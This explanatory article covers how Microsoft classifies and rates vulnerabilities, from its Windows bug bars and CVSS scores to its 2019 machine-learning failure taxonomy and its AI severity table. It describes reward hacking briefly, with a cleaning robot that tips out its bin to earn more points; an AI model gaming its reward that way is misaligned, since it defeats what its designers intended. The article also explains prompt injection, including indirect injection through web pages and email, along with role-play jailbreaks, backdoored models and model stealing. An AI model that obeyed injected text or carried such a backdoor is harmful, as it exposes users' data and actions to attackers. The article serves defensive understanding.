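# How Microsoft classifies and rates vulnerabilities in AI systems

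## What does it mean to rate a software flaw, and how did Microsoft do it before AI?

A vulnerability is a flaw in a computer system that lets someone break its security, for example by reading or changing data they have no right to. Software companies receive reports of more flaws than they can fix at once, so they rank the flaws. The Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC) does this at Microsoft, giving each vulnerability one of four severity ratings: Critical, Important, Moderate or Low. Since 2019 Microsoft has been extending this practice to artificial intelligence. It has published taxonomies of the ways AI systems fail and a severity table for AI vulnerabilities, and it pays outsiders who report certain AI flaws. Its latest taxonomy covers AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools in pursuit of a goal, with some autonomy. Most of the vocabulary comes from ordinary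 software security.

Microsoft has rated the severity of software flaws for a quarter of a century. Directions on Microsoft (2001), an analyst firm, described a first version with three levels, called Critical, Moderate and Low. The Critical level covered flaws that give an attacker administrative control, and the Low level covered flaws that only reveal information about a system. A year later Microsoft added Important between Critical and Moderate, as Fisher reported for eWeek. Microsoft's *Security Update Severity Rating System* still uses the definition of Important that he quoted, almost word for word.

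On that scale, a Critical flaw could let an attacker run code on a machine without the user doing anything beyond ordinary browsing or opening an email. An Important flaw could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a user's data. Microsoft uses Moderate where something such as a login requirement or an unusual configuration greatly reduces the impact, and Low where the nature of the affected component almost eliminates it. The rating reflects the worst theoretical outcome. A separate measure, the Exploitability Index, covers the likelihood of an attack by estimating whether working attack code will appear within thirty days of the update.

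Security people try to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, and an older text of Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* gives examples of how each can be broken. A website visitor who can read a file he should not read has broken its confidentiality. Integrity is the trustworthiness of a resource, and an unprivileged user who can change the permissions on any file has broken it. Availability is the ability to use the resource, and an attacker who can make a server fail takes it away. But a flood of legitimate requests that monopolises the server doesn't count as a vulnerability, so long as the operator still controls the machine.

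### From report to credit

Suppose a researcher finds a programming mistake that lets an ordinary Windows user gain administrator rights, and reports it to MSRC. Microsoft's *Report an issue and submission guidelines* asks for the type of issue, the affected version, step-by-step instructions for reproducing the flaw on a fresh installation, code that demonstrates it, and an explanation of what an attacker could do with it.

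Triage comes next, and Microsoft says it takes up to two US business days. In this step, Microsoft determines only whether the report describes a security vulnerability. If it does and meets the criteria for a fix, it gets a case number and a case manager. MSRC staff then try to reproduce the problem, which takes from a few days to two weeks, and assess its severity.

Microsoft decides whether to fix a flaw in Windows by asking two questions, which it has published since September 2018. Does the flaw violate the goal of a security boundary or a security feature? Is it severe enough? A security boundary separates parts of a system that have different levels of trust. There is a boundary between one user and another, so our researcher's flaw passes the first test. If she had started as an administrator and broken into the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, her flaw would have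 failed that test, because Microsoft already trusts administrators and sets no boundary between them and the kernel.

The severity rating then largely determines whether Microsoft fixes the flaw. Microsoft sends Critical and Important cases to its engineers. It closes Low and Moderate cases, tells the reporter, and keeps the report in mind for future releases. These closed cases appear as "Complete" in the researcher's portal, but Microsoft warns that this doesn't mean the flaw has been fixed.

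Our researcher's case is rated Important, so engineers write a fix, which is usually the longest stage. Meanwhile, a separate team decides whether she qualifies for a bug bounty, a payment for reporting a qualifying vulnerability. The fix normally goes out on Patch Tuesday, the second Tuesday of the month. The flaw also gets an entry in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Its identifier consists of the prefix CVE, a year and a sequence number, according to Microsoft's *MSRC Glossary*. The identifier gives everyone a common way to refer to the flaw but doesn't indicate its severity. She may then discuss her findings in public, and Microsoft credits her on its acknowledgements page unless she has asked it not to.

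### The bug bar

MSRC rates a vulnerability by looking up its type in a bug bar, a published table that assigns a severity rating to each type. For example, a flaw that lets an ordinary user become an administrator is rated "Important". Microsoft uses the table so that two similar reports get the same rating whoever handles them. It first made its Windows bug bar public in September 2018, according to BetaNews' *Microsoft publishes Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* (2018).

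The rows in Microsoft's Windows table describe specific cases. A flaw is Important if it lets a local user with few privileges gain the rights of another user or an administrator, or if a single malicious network packet can crash a server. It is Moderate if opening a Word document crashes the whole machine, and Low if opening a picture crashes only the photo viewer. The rating sometimes depends on how much control the attacker has. On a server, posing as a user of the attacker's choice can be Important, while posing as a random user is Moderate.

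For online services, Microsoft uses a second table that rates a flaw by its type and the data it exposes. Microsoft grades the data into four classes, a process called data classification. The table below combines Microsoft's examples of each class with its ratings for one type of flaw, improper access control, where a service fails to check who may see what.

| Data class | Examples of such data | Example of improper access control | Rating |
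|---|---|---|---|
| Highly Confidential | Payment data, customer data, software tokens | Missing controls expose another customer's sensitive data | Critical |
| Confidential | Confidential source code, business account data | An unprivileged user reaches data meant for privileged users | Important |
| General | Postcodes tied to no individual, real-time location data | An unprivileged user views non-sensitive data without permission | Moderate |
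| Public | Open source code, announced financial reports | An unprivileged user views non-sensitive data not intended to be public | Low |

The steps are not always this regular. An authentication flaw that exposes only General data gets no rating, and an injection flaw (one that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query, for instance) is still rated Moderate in the Public row. Microsoft also considers how easy the flaw is to exploit, and it reserves the right to make exceptions.

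I would not have put real-time location data in the second-lowest class, and perhaps most people wouldn't.

The choice follows from Microsoft's definitions, which grade data by the harm its exposure would do to the business or its shareholders, partners or customers. A stranger's location ranks low by that measure. The grading also matters outside web services because several of the later AI ratings depend on it.

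The Windows table also has a rule for flaws that look minor in isolation. When such a flaw and behaviour that Microsoft intended together amount to a worse type of vulnerability, Microsoft rates the flaw as that worse type. For example, suppose a mistake lets an outsider put a file in a folder, and Windows, by design, runs every program in that folder at start-up. The mistake counts as a flaw that runs the attacker's code. An AI assistant that can read mail and open files has many intended behaviours that a small flaw could combine with.

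### Four words and a number

Alongside its four severity ratings, Microsoft publishes scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a formula that vendors across the industry use to score vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. MSRC has scored Windows and browser flaws this way since 2016, and Microsoft's *Vulnerability Descriptions in the New Version of the Security Update Guide* (2020) extended the scores to every vulnerability.

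The main part of the score, the base score, comes from eight properties of the flaw. Four describe the attack: whether it works over a network, how complex it is, what privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and whether a user has to do something. A fifth, scope, records whether the damage spreads beyond the component that contains the flaw. The other three are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Scores of 9.0 or higher are labelled "Critical", which is confusing because Microsoft uses the same word for something else.

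A flaw's numerical score and Microsoft's own severity rating can differ widely, as they did for a flaw in ASP.NET Core, Microsoft's framework for building web applications. The flaw allowed request smuggling, in which an attacker hides one web request inside another and may get past an application's permission checks. Microsoft fixed it on October 14, 2025, under the identifier CVE-2025-55315. Microsoft rated the flaw Important, even though its score was 9.9, which a Microsoft security manager called the "highest ever" for the framework, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Highest Ever’ Severity Score Assigned by Microsoft to ASP.NET Core Vulnerability*.

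STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-55315* (2025) lists both ratings alongside the score's components, which help explain the disagreement. Nearly all of the flaw's properties raise the numerical score: the attack works over a network, is simple, needs only a basic account and no action by a victim, and has effects beyond the flawed component, with high losses of confidentiality and integrity. But Microsoft's Critical rating is about running code without user interaction, and this flaw bypasses a security feature, which the Windows server table rates Important. The ratings also depend on which worst case is assumed. Microsoft's *Understanding CVE-2025-55315* (2025) explains that the consequences depend on how each application processes requests. A base score assumes a reasonable worst case across all of them.

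This case is not unusual. The security company Tripwire compared the two ratings for 5,926 Microsoft vulnerabilities from 2017 to 2024. The average CVSS score was 7.3 for Critical flaws and only slightly lower, 7.0, for Important ones. Neither rating separates flaws very finely: 80.7% were Important, and more than a quarter had the same CVSS score, 7.8. If a vendor's count is right, the pattern persists. Absolute Security's *September 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026) lists 971 fixes in a single month, 857 of them Important and 112 Critical, and the one flaw that attackers were already exploiting had no CVSS score.

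### What the practice takes for granted

This approach works because ordinary vulnerabilities have certain things in common, starting with an attacker. Microsoft's older definition covers only weaknesses that could let an attacker compromise the product, so a program that corrupts its owner's files on its own has a bug, even a serious one, but not a vulnerability. The weakness must also be unintended. Choosing a weak 40-bit cipher is a design decision, whereas a 256-bit cipher that accidentally discards half of its key is a vulnerability.

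The same definition also requires that someone crossed a boundary. Windows asks for consent when an administrator makes a significant change, but a trick that avoids this prompt is not a vulnerability, because Microsoft never promised that the prompt would stop anyone.

Finally, MSRC can reproduce the flaw and engineers can fix it. Microsoft's current *Definition of a Security Vulnerability*, which adopts the CVE programme's wording, places the weakness in "computational logic (e.g., code)" and describes the usual remedy as a change to that code.

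*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, a study from September 2025, notes that AI vulnerabilities often exploit probabilistic systems and fall outside traditional threat models, which makes them harder to classify, report and fix. The study makes this point only in passing, but it holds for language models because the same attack may succeed on one try and fail on the next, even with identical input, and there may be no faulty line of code for an engineer to correct.

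### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

The boundary is the hardest part to apply to AI systems. A language model receives text that includes its operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any documents, and it can mistake one for another.

Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input so that it does something its operator or user did not intend. For example, a customer might tell a furniture shop's chatbot, which is meant to discuss only furniture, to answer in pirate verse, and the chatbot might comply. This harms no one, and Microsoft would not call it a vulnerability. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) states that the ability to inject text is a vulnerability only if the text substantially changes what the model does. Microsoft's later AI severity table narrows the term further, to injections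 with a specific security impact.

In indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft also calls XPIA, the instructions arrive through outside content that the model reads. For example, an attacker could add a line to a recipe page telling any AI that summarises it to recommend pineapple. A user who hasn't noticed the line then asks an assistant for a summary and gets advice about pineapple. As in a traditional software attack, there is an attacker, a victim and a system between them that the attacker should not be able to control. Security teams worry about this kind of prompt injection most because similar instructions in an email could put the user's private files at risk.

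A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output its safeguards should block. For example, a children's homework helper that refuses to swear might do so when a pupil asks it to play a grumpy sea captain. The attacker is usually the person who sees the result, so it is much less obvious whose security has suffered.

### The documents in order

Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) traces the company's work on AI failures back to 2019. The main dates are these:

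- **November 2019:** Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) publish a supplement to the bug bar for machine learning. They organise it around *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, a taxonomy by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and four co-authors, but cover only deliberate attacks.
- **2020:** Microsoft, the non-profit MITRE and 11 other organisations compile the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that later becomes MITRE ATLAS.
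- **August 8, 2023:** Microsoft announces its severity classification for AI systems.
- **April 24, 2025:** Microsoft releases the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents, the work of its AI Red Team, a group that attacks the company's own AI systems to find their failures.
- **June 4, 2026:** Microsoft (2026) issues version 2.0 of that taxonomy, with seven new failure modes, after a year of testing deployed agents.

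## How did Microsoft sort the failures of machine learning in 2019?

Many machine-learning products of 2019 did one narrow job. A programmer gave an algorithm thousands of examples, and the algorithm adjusted a set of internal numbers (the model) until its predictions matched the examples. The model then sorted emails into spam and non-spam, or estimated a patient's dose of a drug. Researchers kept finding ways to make such models fail. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) reports that more than 200 papers on attacks alone appeared in two years. Engineers, lawyers and policymakers found it hard to keep up.

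The five authors, who worked at Microsoft, Harvard Law School and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wanted a single list of attacks and accidents, with names that programmers, lawyers and policymakers could share. They drafted a first version in 2018, then tested it with teams across Microsoft, 23 outside partners, standards organisations and governments. The developers and lawyers who saw it tended to think of each failure as a familiar kind of hacking, such as copying data off a server. The authors thought this was often wrong, in ways that mattered for both engineering and law, so they set out to mark the differences.

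### The seventeen failures

A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system can fail. Microsoft's 2019 taxonomy lists eleven intentional failure modes, in which an attacker tries to cause a wrong answer, learn private data or steal the model. It also lists six unintentional ones, in which the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome" without being attacked.

| No. | Failure | What happens | What suffers | Does the attacker break access rules? |
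|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perturbation | An attacker alters an input to get the answer she wants | Integrity | No |
| 2 | Poisoning | An attacker contaminates the training data | Integrity | No |
| 3 | Model inversion | An attacker recovers private data behind the model by querying it | Confidentiality | No |
| 4 | Membership inference | An attacker works out whether a given record was in the training data | Confidentiality | No |
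| 5 | Model stealing | An attacker rebuilds the model from its answers | Confidentiality | No |
| 6 | Reprogramming | An attacker's crafted queries make the system do a different task | Integrity, availability | No |
| 7 | Physical adversarial example | An attacker misleads the system with a real object, such as special eyewear | Integrity | No |
| 8 | Malicious provider recovers training data | The supplier of a model extracts the customer's data from it | Confidentiality | Yes |
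| 9 | Supply chain attack | An attacker tampers with a shared model that others download | Integrity | Yes |
| 10 | Backdoored model | A supplier trains a model to misbehave on a secret trigger | Confidentiality, integrity | Yes |
| 11 | Exploited software dependencies | An attacker uses an ordinary software flaw beneath the model | All three | Yes |
| 12 | Reward hacking | The reward that the designer wrote differs from what he wanted | Safety | No attacker |
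| 13 | Side effects | The system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal | Safety | No attacker |
| 14 | Distributional shift | The system cannot adapt when its environment changes | Safety | No attacker |
| 15 | Natural adversarial examples | The system gets an unaltered input wrong | Safety | No attacker |
| 16 | Common corruption | Fog, noise, tilting or zooming confuses the system | Safety | No attacker |
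| 17 | Incomplete testing | Nobody tested the system in realistic conditions | Safety | No attacker |

For each attack, Microsoft also recorded how much the attacker must know. A black-box attacker can only send queries and read the answers, while a white-box attacker knows the algorithm or has the model's source code.

### How the main attacks work

Perturbation starts with an input that the system handles correctly. An image classifier computes a score for every possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. Each pixel contributes a little to those scores, so many tiny changes that favor the same wrong label can raise its score above that of the right one. The picture may look much the same to a person. In the paper's medical example, researchers used a black-box attack that added noise to an X-ray image and changed the system's classification from normal to abnormal.

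Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is learning. A model fits whatever examples it gets, including false ones. "Failure Modes in Machine Learning" describes an experiment with warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding if the dose is too high. Researchers had a dataset for predicting each patient's dose from demographic and other information, and they made 8% of the records malicious. The predicted dose changed by 75.06% for half of the patients. This attack was indiscriminate, meaning that it spoiled predictions broadly. A targeted attack aims to cause particular errors, such as making a virus scanner mistake a rival product for a virus.

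Microsoft had experienced poisoning itself. Tay, a chatbot it put on Twitter in 2016, trained on some of its past conversations, so hostile users could corrupt what it said later.

Model inversion works backwards from a model's output to infer its input. Suppose a face recognition system takes a photo and returns a name with a confidence level. An attacker who knows only the name can start from a blank image and repeatedly change it, keeping the changes that raise the system's confidence in that name. The image gradually comes to resemble the person's face. Researchers who did this showed their reconstructions to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who picked the right person from a line-up with 95% accuracy. The researchers also tested model inversion on a model built from 332 responses to a survey about how people like their steak. The survey included some more personal questions, and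 they used the model to infer who had admitted to cheating on a partner.

Membership inference reveals only whether a record the attacker already has was in the model's training data. Models are often more confident about examples they have seen before, so unusual confidence is a clue. The answer can still be damaging, since a record's presence in a clinic's training data reveals that the person was a patient there. The paper's example, in which researchers predicted a patient's main procedure from age, gender and hospital, doesn't match its own definition. That would be inferring an unknown detail about the patient, which Microsoft now lists separately as attribute inference.

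Model stealing is easiest to see with arithmetic. Suppose a lender's model computes

score = a × income + b × debt + c

and keeps a, b and c secret. Each query with a known income and debt produces one equation, so three well-chosen queries are enough to find all three numbers. Real models have many more unknowns and usually return probabilities, but the principle carries over to some of them. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, a companion guide to the taxonomy, call this equation solving. In the taxonomy's example, researchers copied a model that classified people as good or bad credit risks. The model ran on BigML, a commercial machine-learning service, and the copying took 1,150 queries and less than ten minutes.

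A copied model can be worth more than the fees it saves. A spammer who has copied a spam filter can test messages on the copy for as long as he likes, without the filter's owner seeing, and send only the ones that pass.

### Laboratory attacks and real ones

Most of these examples come from researchers, and for years there was little sign of anyone else using the techniques. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), by September 2022 only one of MITRE's case studies of attacks on AI systems, Tay, resembled a real attack of a standard type from the research literature. The AI Incident Database also contained only one malicious incident that clearly matched one of those types. Both were cases of data poisoning.

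This is weak evidence that the attacks were rare. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* also warns that organisations may prefer not to learn about vulnerabilities in their AI systems, and a company that doesn't record queries is unlikely to notice that someone copied its model. But the evidence still suggests caution about the figures above, which show what was possible with particular models and datasets and are not estimates of what a typical attacker achieves.

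The categories have lasted fairly well. Microsoft still lists perturbation, membership inference and model theft in its current severity table. *Securing AI Systems*, a later Japanese guide by Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, covers both predictive and generative AI. It too identifies eleven main types of attack, and it links them to confidentiality, integrity and availability.

The 2019 list does not include prompt injection. The closest entry is reprogramming, but its example is an image classifier that researchers repurposed to count squares. This suggests that an assistant with access to someone's email still seemed far off.

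### Failures without an attacker

Reward hacking occurs in reinforcement learning, where a program tries out actions, receives a number (the reward) for the results, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. The designer has to express what he wants as a number, and it's easy to get this slightly wrong. Suppose a cleaning robot gets a point for every piece of rubbish it drops in the bin. Training favours whatever behaviour collects the most points, so the robot may learn to keep tipping the bin out and refilling it. This maximises the reward as specified but leaves the floor dirty.

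Side effects occur when the reward leaves out something that matters. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way. Distributional shift occurs when conditions change after training. In one experiment, researchers trained two reinforcement-learning programs to reach a goal in a simulation without touching lava. Both learned to do this, but failed when the researchers moved the lava slightly.

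In December 2019, Ganesh Pai objected on a mailing list for safety engineers that some of the entries describe how a machine-learning component fails, while others describe steps in its development that could cause such failures (Pai, 2019, *Failure Modes in ML*). He asked whether it was common to combine the two. In safety engineering, a valve that sticks open is a failure mode and poor maintenance is a cause. Pai named no entries, but incomplete testing looks like a cause by this standard. Poisoning arguably does too, since the resulting failure is the wrong dose.

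The objection seems right. A self-driving car might run a stop sign because a sticker triggered a backdoor, someone shone a coloured light on the sign, there was fog, or the sign had blown down in a situation nobody tested. The car does the same thing each time, but the taxonomy puts these cases in four different rows. This is fine for an engineer who wants a checklist of things to prevent, but less suitable for anyone who wants to count failures or rate how bad they are.

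### Attacks that break no access rule

The access column is the most original part of the taxonomy. It records whether the attacker violates the traditional technological idea of access or authorisation. Siva Kumar and colleagues answered no for the first seven attacks.

The paper gives almost the same reasons each time. The attacker needs no special privileges. An attacker with an altered X-ray prepares it offline, then submits it as a legitimate user would submit a real one. Corrupting Tay required only a Twitter account. The paper hedges this judgement in wording that is unusual for a security document but probably honest: "it feels like the attacker is not misusing the system".

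Attacks that use only ordinary queries don't fit easily with the idea of a vulnerability. When Microsoft assesses a flaw in Windows, it first asks whether the flaw violates a security boundary or feature. Someone who sends such a query to a service they are allowed to use doesn't seem to have violated either.

Ordinary hacking often starts at a public interface too. For example, an attacker might type a database command into a website's search box, which is open to everyone, but that attack gets around a rule the programmer wrote, such as one that lets customers see only their own orders. The credit model had no rule about which 1,150 questions a customer could ask. It answered each one as its owner intended, and only the answers taken together amounted to theft.

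"Failure Modes in Machine Learning" defines confidentiality as an assurance that only authorised parties can access the data, algorithm and model, and it classifies model stealing as a breach of confidentiality. The thief therefore obtains a model she was not authorised to have, using only actions she was authorised to take.

Still, whether the column's "no" is right depends on how the attacker carries out the attack. Marshall and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a model on oil prices from a trusted website, which an attacker has broken into. That is both poisoning and ordinary unauthorised access. Their example of reprogramming involves a face recognition service with weak access controls. A strict version of the table would say "it depends" for at least these two attacks.

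Computer-crime law has a similar difficulty. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, depends heavily on whether someone accessed a computer without authorisation or exceeded their authorised access. If a model thief did neither, a prosecutor or victim might have to rely on something else, such as the service's terms of use or trade secret law. The authors recommend that policymakers read a paper called *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?*, among others, but don't claim to know the answer.

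The law is unclear even on the four attacks marked "yes". A supplier who recovers a customer's training data is abusing a position of trust, but their contract may allow the access. Putting malicious code into a public collection of models feels like a violation, according to the paper, but may not fit existing law. The paper leaves three questions open: whether the collection's operator has failed in a duty of care, whether the Act covers the person who tampered with the model, and whether a developer who used the model unknowingly is liable to her customers. The entry for exploited software dependencies also attributes the attack to a trusted party, which looks like a slip, because someone who exploits an ordinary software bug is often a stranger.

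The problem has grown since 2019. AI systems "assume all input is valid" (Microsoft, 2026), which leaves them open to prompt injection. Yonatan Zunger, a deputy chief information security officer at Microsoft, said that AI "dissolves the discrete trust zones" that the company's traditional security process relied on (The Hacker News, 2026).

### From taxonomy to bug bar

That process is the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a set of practices for finding flaws before software reaches customers. It grew out of security problems in 2001 and 2002. In July 2001 the Code Red worm spread through Microsoft's web server software because of a mistake in a single line of code, and the following January Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months to fix its known security bugs.

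Siva Kumar and colleagues credit their taxonomy with changing the SDL across the company. Engineers who build machine-learning systems got a threat model, a structured guide to possible attacks that they work through before release. Security incident responders got a supplement to the bug bar. Andrew Marshall, Jugal Parikh, Emre Kiciman and Siva Kumar wrote both documents.

The supplement lists nine threats instead of eleven. Marshall and colleagues left out exploited software dependencies, presumably because the ordinary bug bar already covers ordinary software flaws. They also merged the malicious provider and the backdoored model into one entry. The merged entry has the word "backdoor" in its name, but its description covers only the recovery of private training data and leaves out the stop sign with a secret trigger.

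The lack of severity ratings is a more important gap. According to the taxonomy, the bug bar rates every machine-learning vulnerability, but in March 2026 the supplement contained descriptions and examples without ratings, and referred readers to the severity classification that MSRC announced in 2023. The companion guide of November 2019 does have ratings. They may not match what the supplement first contained, but they show how the same four people judged severity at the time.

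| Attack | Ordinary problem the guide compares it to | Severity in the guide | Place in the supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation towards a chosen answer | Remote elevation of privilege | Critical | Listed |
| Perturbation that causes random errors or lowers confidence | Temporary denial of service | Important | Listed |
| Targeted poisoning | A compromised machine on the network | Critical | Listed |
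| Indiscriminate poisoning | Denial of service against a valuable asset | Important | Listed |
| Model inversion | Covert disclosure of information | Important, or Critical for sensitive or personal data | Listed |
| Membership inference | A data privacy problem | None | Listed |
| Model stealing | Tampering or disclosure, with a question mark | Important for security-sensitive models, otherwise Moderate | Listed |
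| Reprogramming | Abuse of a service | Important to Critical | Listed |
| Physical adversarial example | Elevation of privilege, remote code execution | Critical | Listed |
| Malicious provider recovers training data | Targeted disclosure of information | Important for personal data, otherwise Moderate | Merged with backdoored model |
| Supply chain attack | An app store that unknowingly hosts malware | Critical | Listed |
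| Backdoored model | A compromised software update | Critical | Merged with malicious provider |
| Exploited software dependencies | An ordinary software flaw | Up to Critical | Left out |

Marshall and colleagues paired each attack with a familiar kind of security problem. This makes sense for an incident team that has to act quickly and already knows how to handle, say, a denial of service (an attack that makes a system unavailable). But some of the comparisons don't fit well. In the guide's description of perturbation, they warn that the result isn't necessarily an elevation of privilege (an attacker gaining rights she shouldn't have). A few lines later they compare the worst kinds of perturbation to exactly that, reasoning that the attacker now controls the model. For model stealing, they suggest "read-only tampering", which is close to a contradiction in terms, and end the entry with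 a question mark.

Microsoft also rates similar leaks of personal data differently. A flaw is Critical if it lets an outsider reconstruct the data by querying a model, but only Important if it lets a malicious supplier recover the same sort of data. Microsoft gives no reason for the difference, though the harm to the person whose data leaks may be the same.

The authors did not rate membership inference because they considered it "a privacy issue, not a security issue" and wanted Microsoft's privacy staff to handle it, but they still included it in the supplement. Microsoft now rates membership inference Moderate or Low and can rate model theft Critical.

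The supplement expressly covers only malicious behaviour, so it leaves out all six unintentional failures, although it notes that the research behind it also deals with accidents. The guide calls physical and psychological harm to users a "catastrophic risk" to a product, but it too covers only the eleven attacks.

In the stop sign example, the guide rates the flaw Critical if someone shines a coloured light on the sign so that the car fails to recognise it. Neither document has an entry for a car that drives on after the wind has knocked the sign down, although the taxonomy cites researchers who considered this the more realistic danger.

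### Was anyone ready to use it?

Early in 2020, Microsoft staff published interviews with 28 organisations about how they protected their machine-learning systems (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020, *Adversarial Machine Learning*). The interviewers spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each organisation, who were sometimes the same person. Ten of the organisations were cybersecurity firms, five worked in healthcare and four were government bodies. Eighteen of the 28 had more than 1,000 employees.

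Only three of the 28 organisations said that they secured their machine-learning systems. Another 22 said that they did not, and three government organisations gave no satisfactory answer. Elsewhere, the paper gives the number without the right tools as 25, which seems to count the three government organisations as unprepared. Only five organisations claimed a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were prepared to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst, who was more worried about fraudulent emails and malware, said that such attacks looked "futuristic".

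The interviewers went through the taxonomy's eleven attacks and asked which one would hurt the organisation most:

| Attack | Votes |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Model inversion | 4 |
| Backdoored model | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Perturbation | 2 |
| The other five attacks | 0 |

The votes add up to 29, one more than the number of organisations, even though each could choose only one attack. The error is too small to affect the order. Poisoning came first, perhaps because people remembered Tay. A financial technology company mentioned the chatbot when explaining its worry about bad recommendations to customers. The threat-modelling guide also calls poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning. Physical attacks got no votes, but the authors point out that the organisations they interviewed didn't make cars or drones.

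Many security analysts assumed that popular toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were already secure against these attacks because large companies had released them. Organisations that rented machine learning as a service expected the provider to protect against them. These assumptions are reasonable for ordinary software, where a well-known library has usually had a lot of testing.

The sample was small and came mostly from the United States and Europe. It excluded start-ups and heavily over-represented organisations that care about security, so the overall situation in 2020 was probably worse. Like the bug bar supplement, the study covered only attackers.

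Siva Kumar and Marshall had both worked on the 2019 bug bar supplement, yet three months later they and their co-authors wrote that it was "not clear how ML vulnerabilities should be scored" to account for risk and impact. They wanted researchers to register machine-learning vulnerabilities in a public system like CVE. They also noted that organisations could not scan their own models for known flaws the way they scan ordinary software.

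How to fix the flaws was also unclear. When users corrupted Tay, Microsoft took it offline, but a company can't easily do that with a model that already runs on its customers' devices. Retraining might not help either, since an attack that works on one model often works on another. Siva Kumar and colleagues could not say how a company would check that its repaired model still performed as well as the old one and no longer had the same vulnerability.

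## How does Microsoft decide how severe an AI vulnerability is?

Microsoft rates AI vulnerabilities using its Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems, a bug bar with the same four ratings it uses for Windows. The classification covers every kind of AI model, from image classifiers to chatbots. Early in 2020, Microsoft's staff didn't know how to score a flaw in a machine-learning model. The company announced the classification in August 2023 and has since revised it. The ratings below come from the version online in June 2026.

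This version has two categories of vulnerability, and their names are easy to confuse because "inference" has two meanings. In machine learning, inference means running a finished model on a new input to get an answer, so inference manipulation means tampering with individual answers without changing the model. Inferential information disclosure uses the everyday meaning, because the attacker uses the model's answers to work out secrets about the model, its training data or what other people have typed into it.

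### The ratings

The two types of inference manipulation are prompt injection and input perturbation, which the 2019 taxonomy called "perturbation." Microsoft rates both by what the attacker achieves and whether the attack requires a user to do anything.

| What the attacker achieves | Does a user have to act? | Prompt injection | Input perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets another user's data out, or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf | No | Critical | Critical |
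| The same | Yes, with one or more clicks | Important | Important |
| Only influences or manipulates the output | Makes no difference | No rating | No rating |

A privileged action might be sending an email from the victim's account or deleting their files. An attack is "zero-click" if it succeeds without any action by the victim. Microsoft treats manipulated output with no further security effect as a content-related issue. MSRC decides whether a report of such an issue is in scope for investigation but doesn't rate its severity.

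These rows fit prompt injection better than perturbation. Microsoft's example of perturbation is an altered image that a model misclassifies, which doesn't usually move anyone's data. The altered X-ray in the 2019 taxonomy would probably get no rating today, although the threat-modelling guide from the same year rated such attacks Critical.

Perturbation can still be rated Critical if the classifier is used to protect something. Suppose an attacker alters a photo so that a face recognition login mistakes her for another employee. She can then act as him without his having to click on anything. But when Microsoft announced the scheme, it said that the altered inputs had to produce errors consistently, and that finding some wrong answers wasn't enough.

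Microsoft rates the six types of inferential information disclosure by data class. The following example illustrates how the types differ. A clinic trains a model on its patients' records, including Mr Lund's, and lets doctors query it.

| Type | What the attacker gets | Highly Confidential or Confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | A working copy of the clinic's model | Critical | Important | Low |
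| Training data reconstruction | A close copy of Mr Lund's record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Attribute inference | His diagnosis, worked out from details the attacker already knew | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Input extraction | What another doctor typed into the model | Important | Low | Low |
| Membership inference | Whether his record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Property inference | What share of the patients have a certain disease | Moderate | Low | Low |

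The data class is the class of the information the attacker is trying to get. For model theft, that information is the model's architecture or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. For input extraction, it is the users' inputs, and for the other four types, it is the training data.

Microsoft rates membership inference and property inference no higher than Moderate. MSRC normally closes Moderate cases without sending them to engineers, so a flaw that reveals who attended a clinic might go unfixed, even though it concerns medical records.

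The AI table also gives the same severity rating for Microsoft's two most sensitive data classes, Confidential and Highly Confidential. In the bug bar for online services, Highly Confidential data leads to a higher rating.

### From a report to a rating

Microsoft doesn't set out its reasoning as a series of steps, but its documents suggest roughly this order:

1. **Does an older bug bar already cover the flaw?** If an outsider can download a model's weights because someone misconfigured a storage account, Microsoft treats this as ordinary information disclosure. Altering the stored weights is tampering, and making a model respond slowly is denial of service. The AI table is for attacks that work through the model itself.
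2. **Does it affect anyone other than the attacker?** A user who tricks a chatbot into showing him strange output has no victim, so his trick is out of scope. Microsoft suggests that he use the product's feedback button instead. In a case of model theft, the victim is the model's owner.
3. **What can the attacker do?** An injection has to expose another user's data or let the attacker act as that user. For an inference about secret information, the attacker has to reach a "sufficient level of confidence or accuracy".
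4. **Does a user have to act, or what data is involved?** Microsoft uses the clicks for inference manipulation and the data class for inferential disclosure.
5. **How easy is the flaw to exploit?** Microsoft considers this too, but publishes no formula for it.

Andrew Paverd, a research manager at Microsoft, described a similar test in *Hunting for AI Bug Bounty* (2024), an episode of The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast. He said Microsoft would immediately address a prompt injection that could harm other users. If an injection only made the AI "behave slightly differently", the company would first ask whether it met the bar.

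In practice, the steps overlap. According to Paverd, MSRC judges a vulnerability's severity together with the product's engineers, who are already working on a fix.

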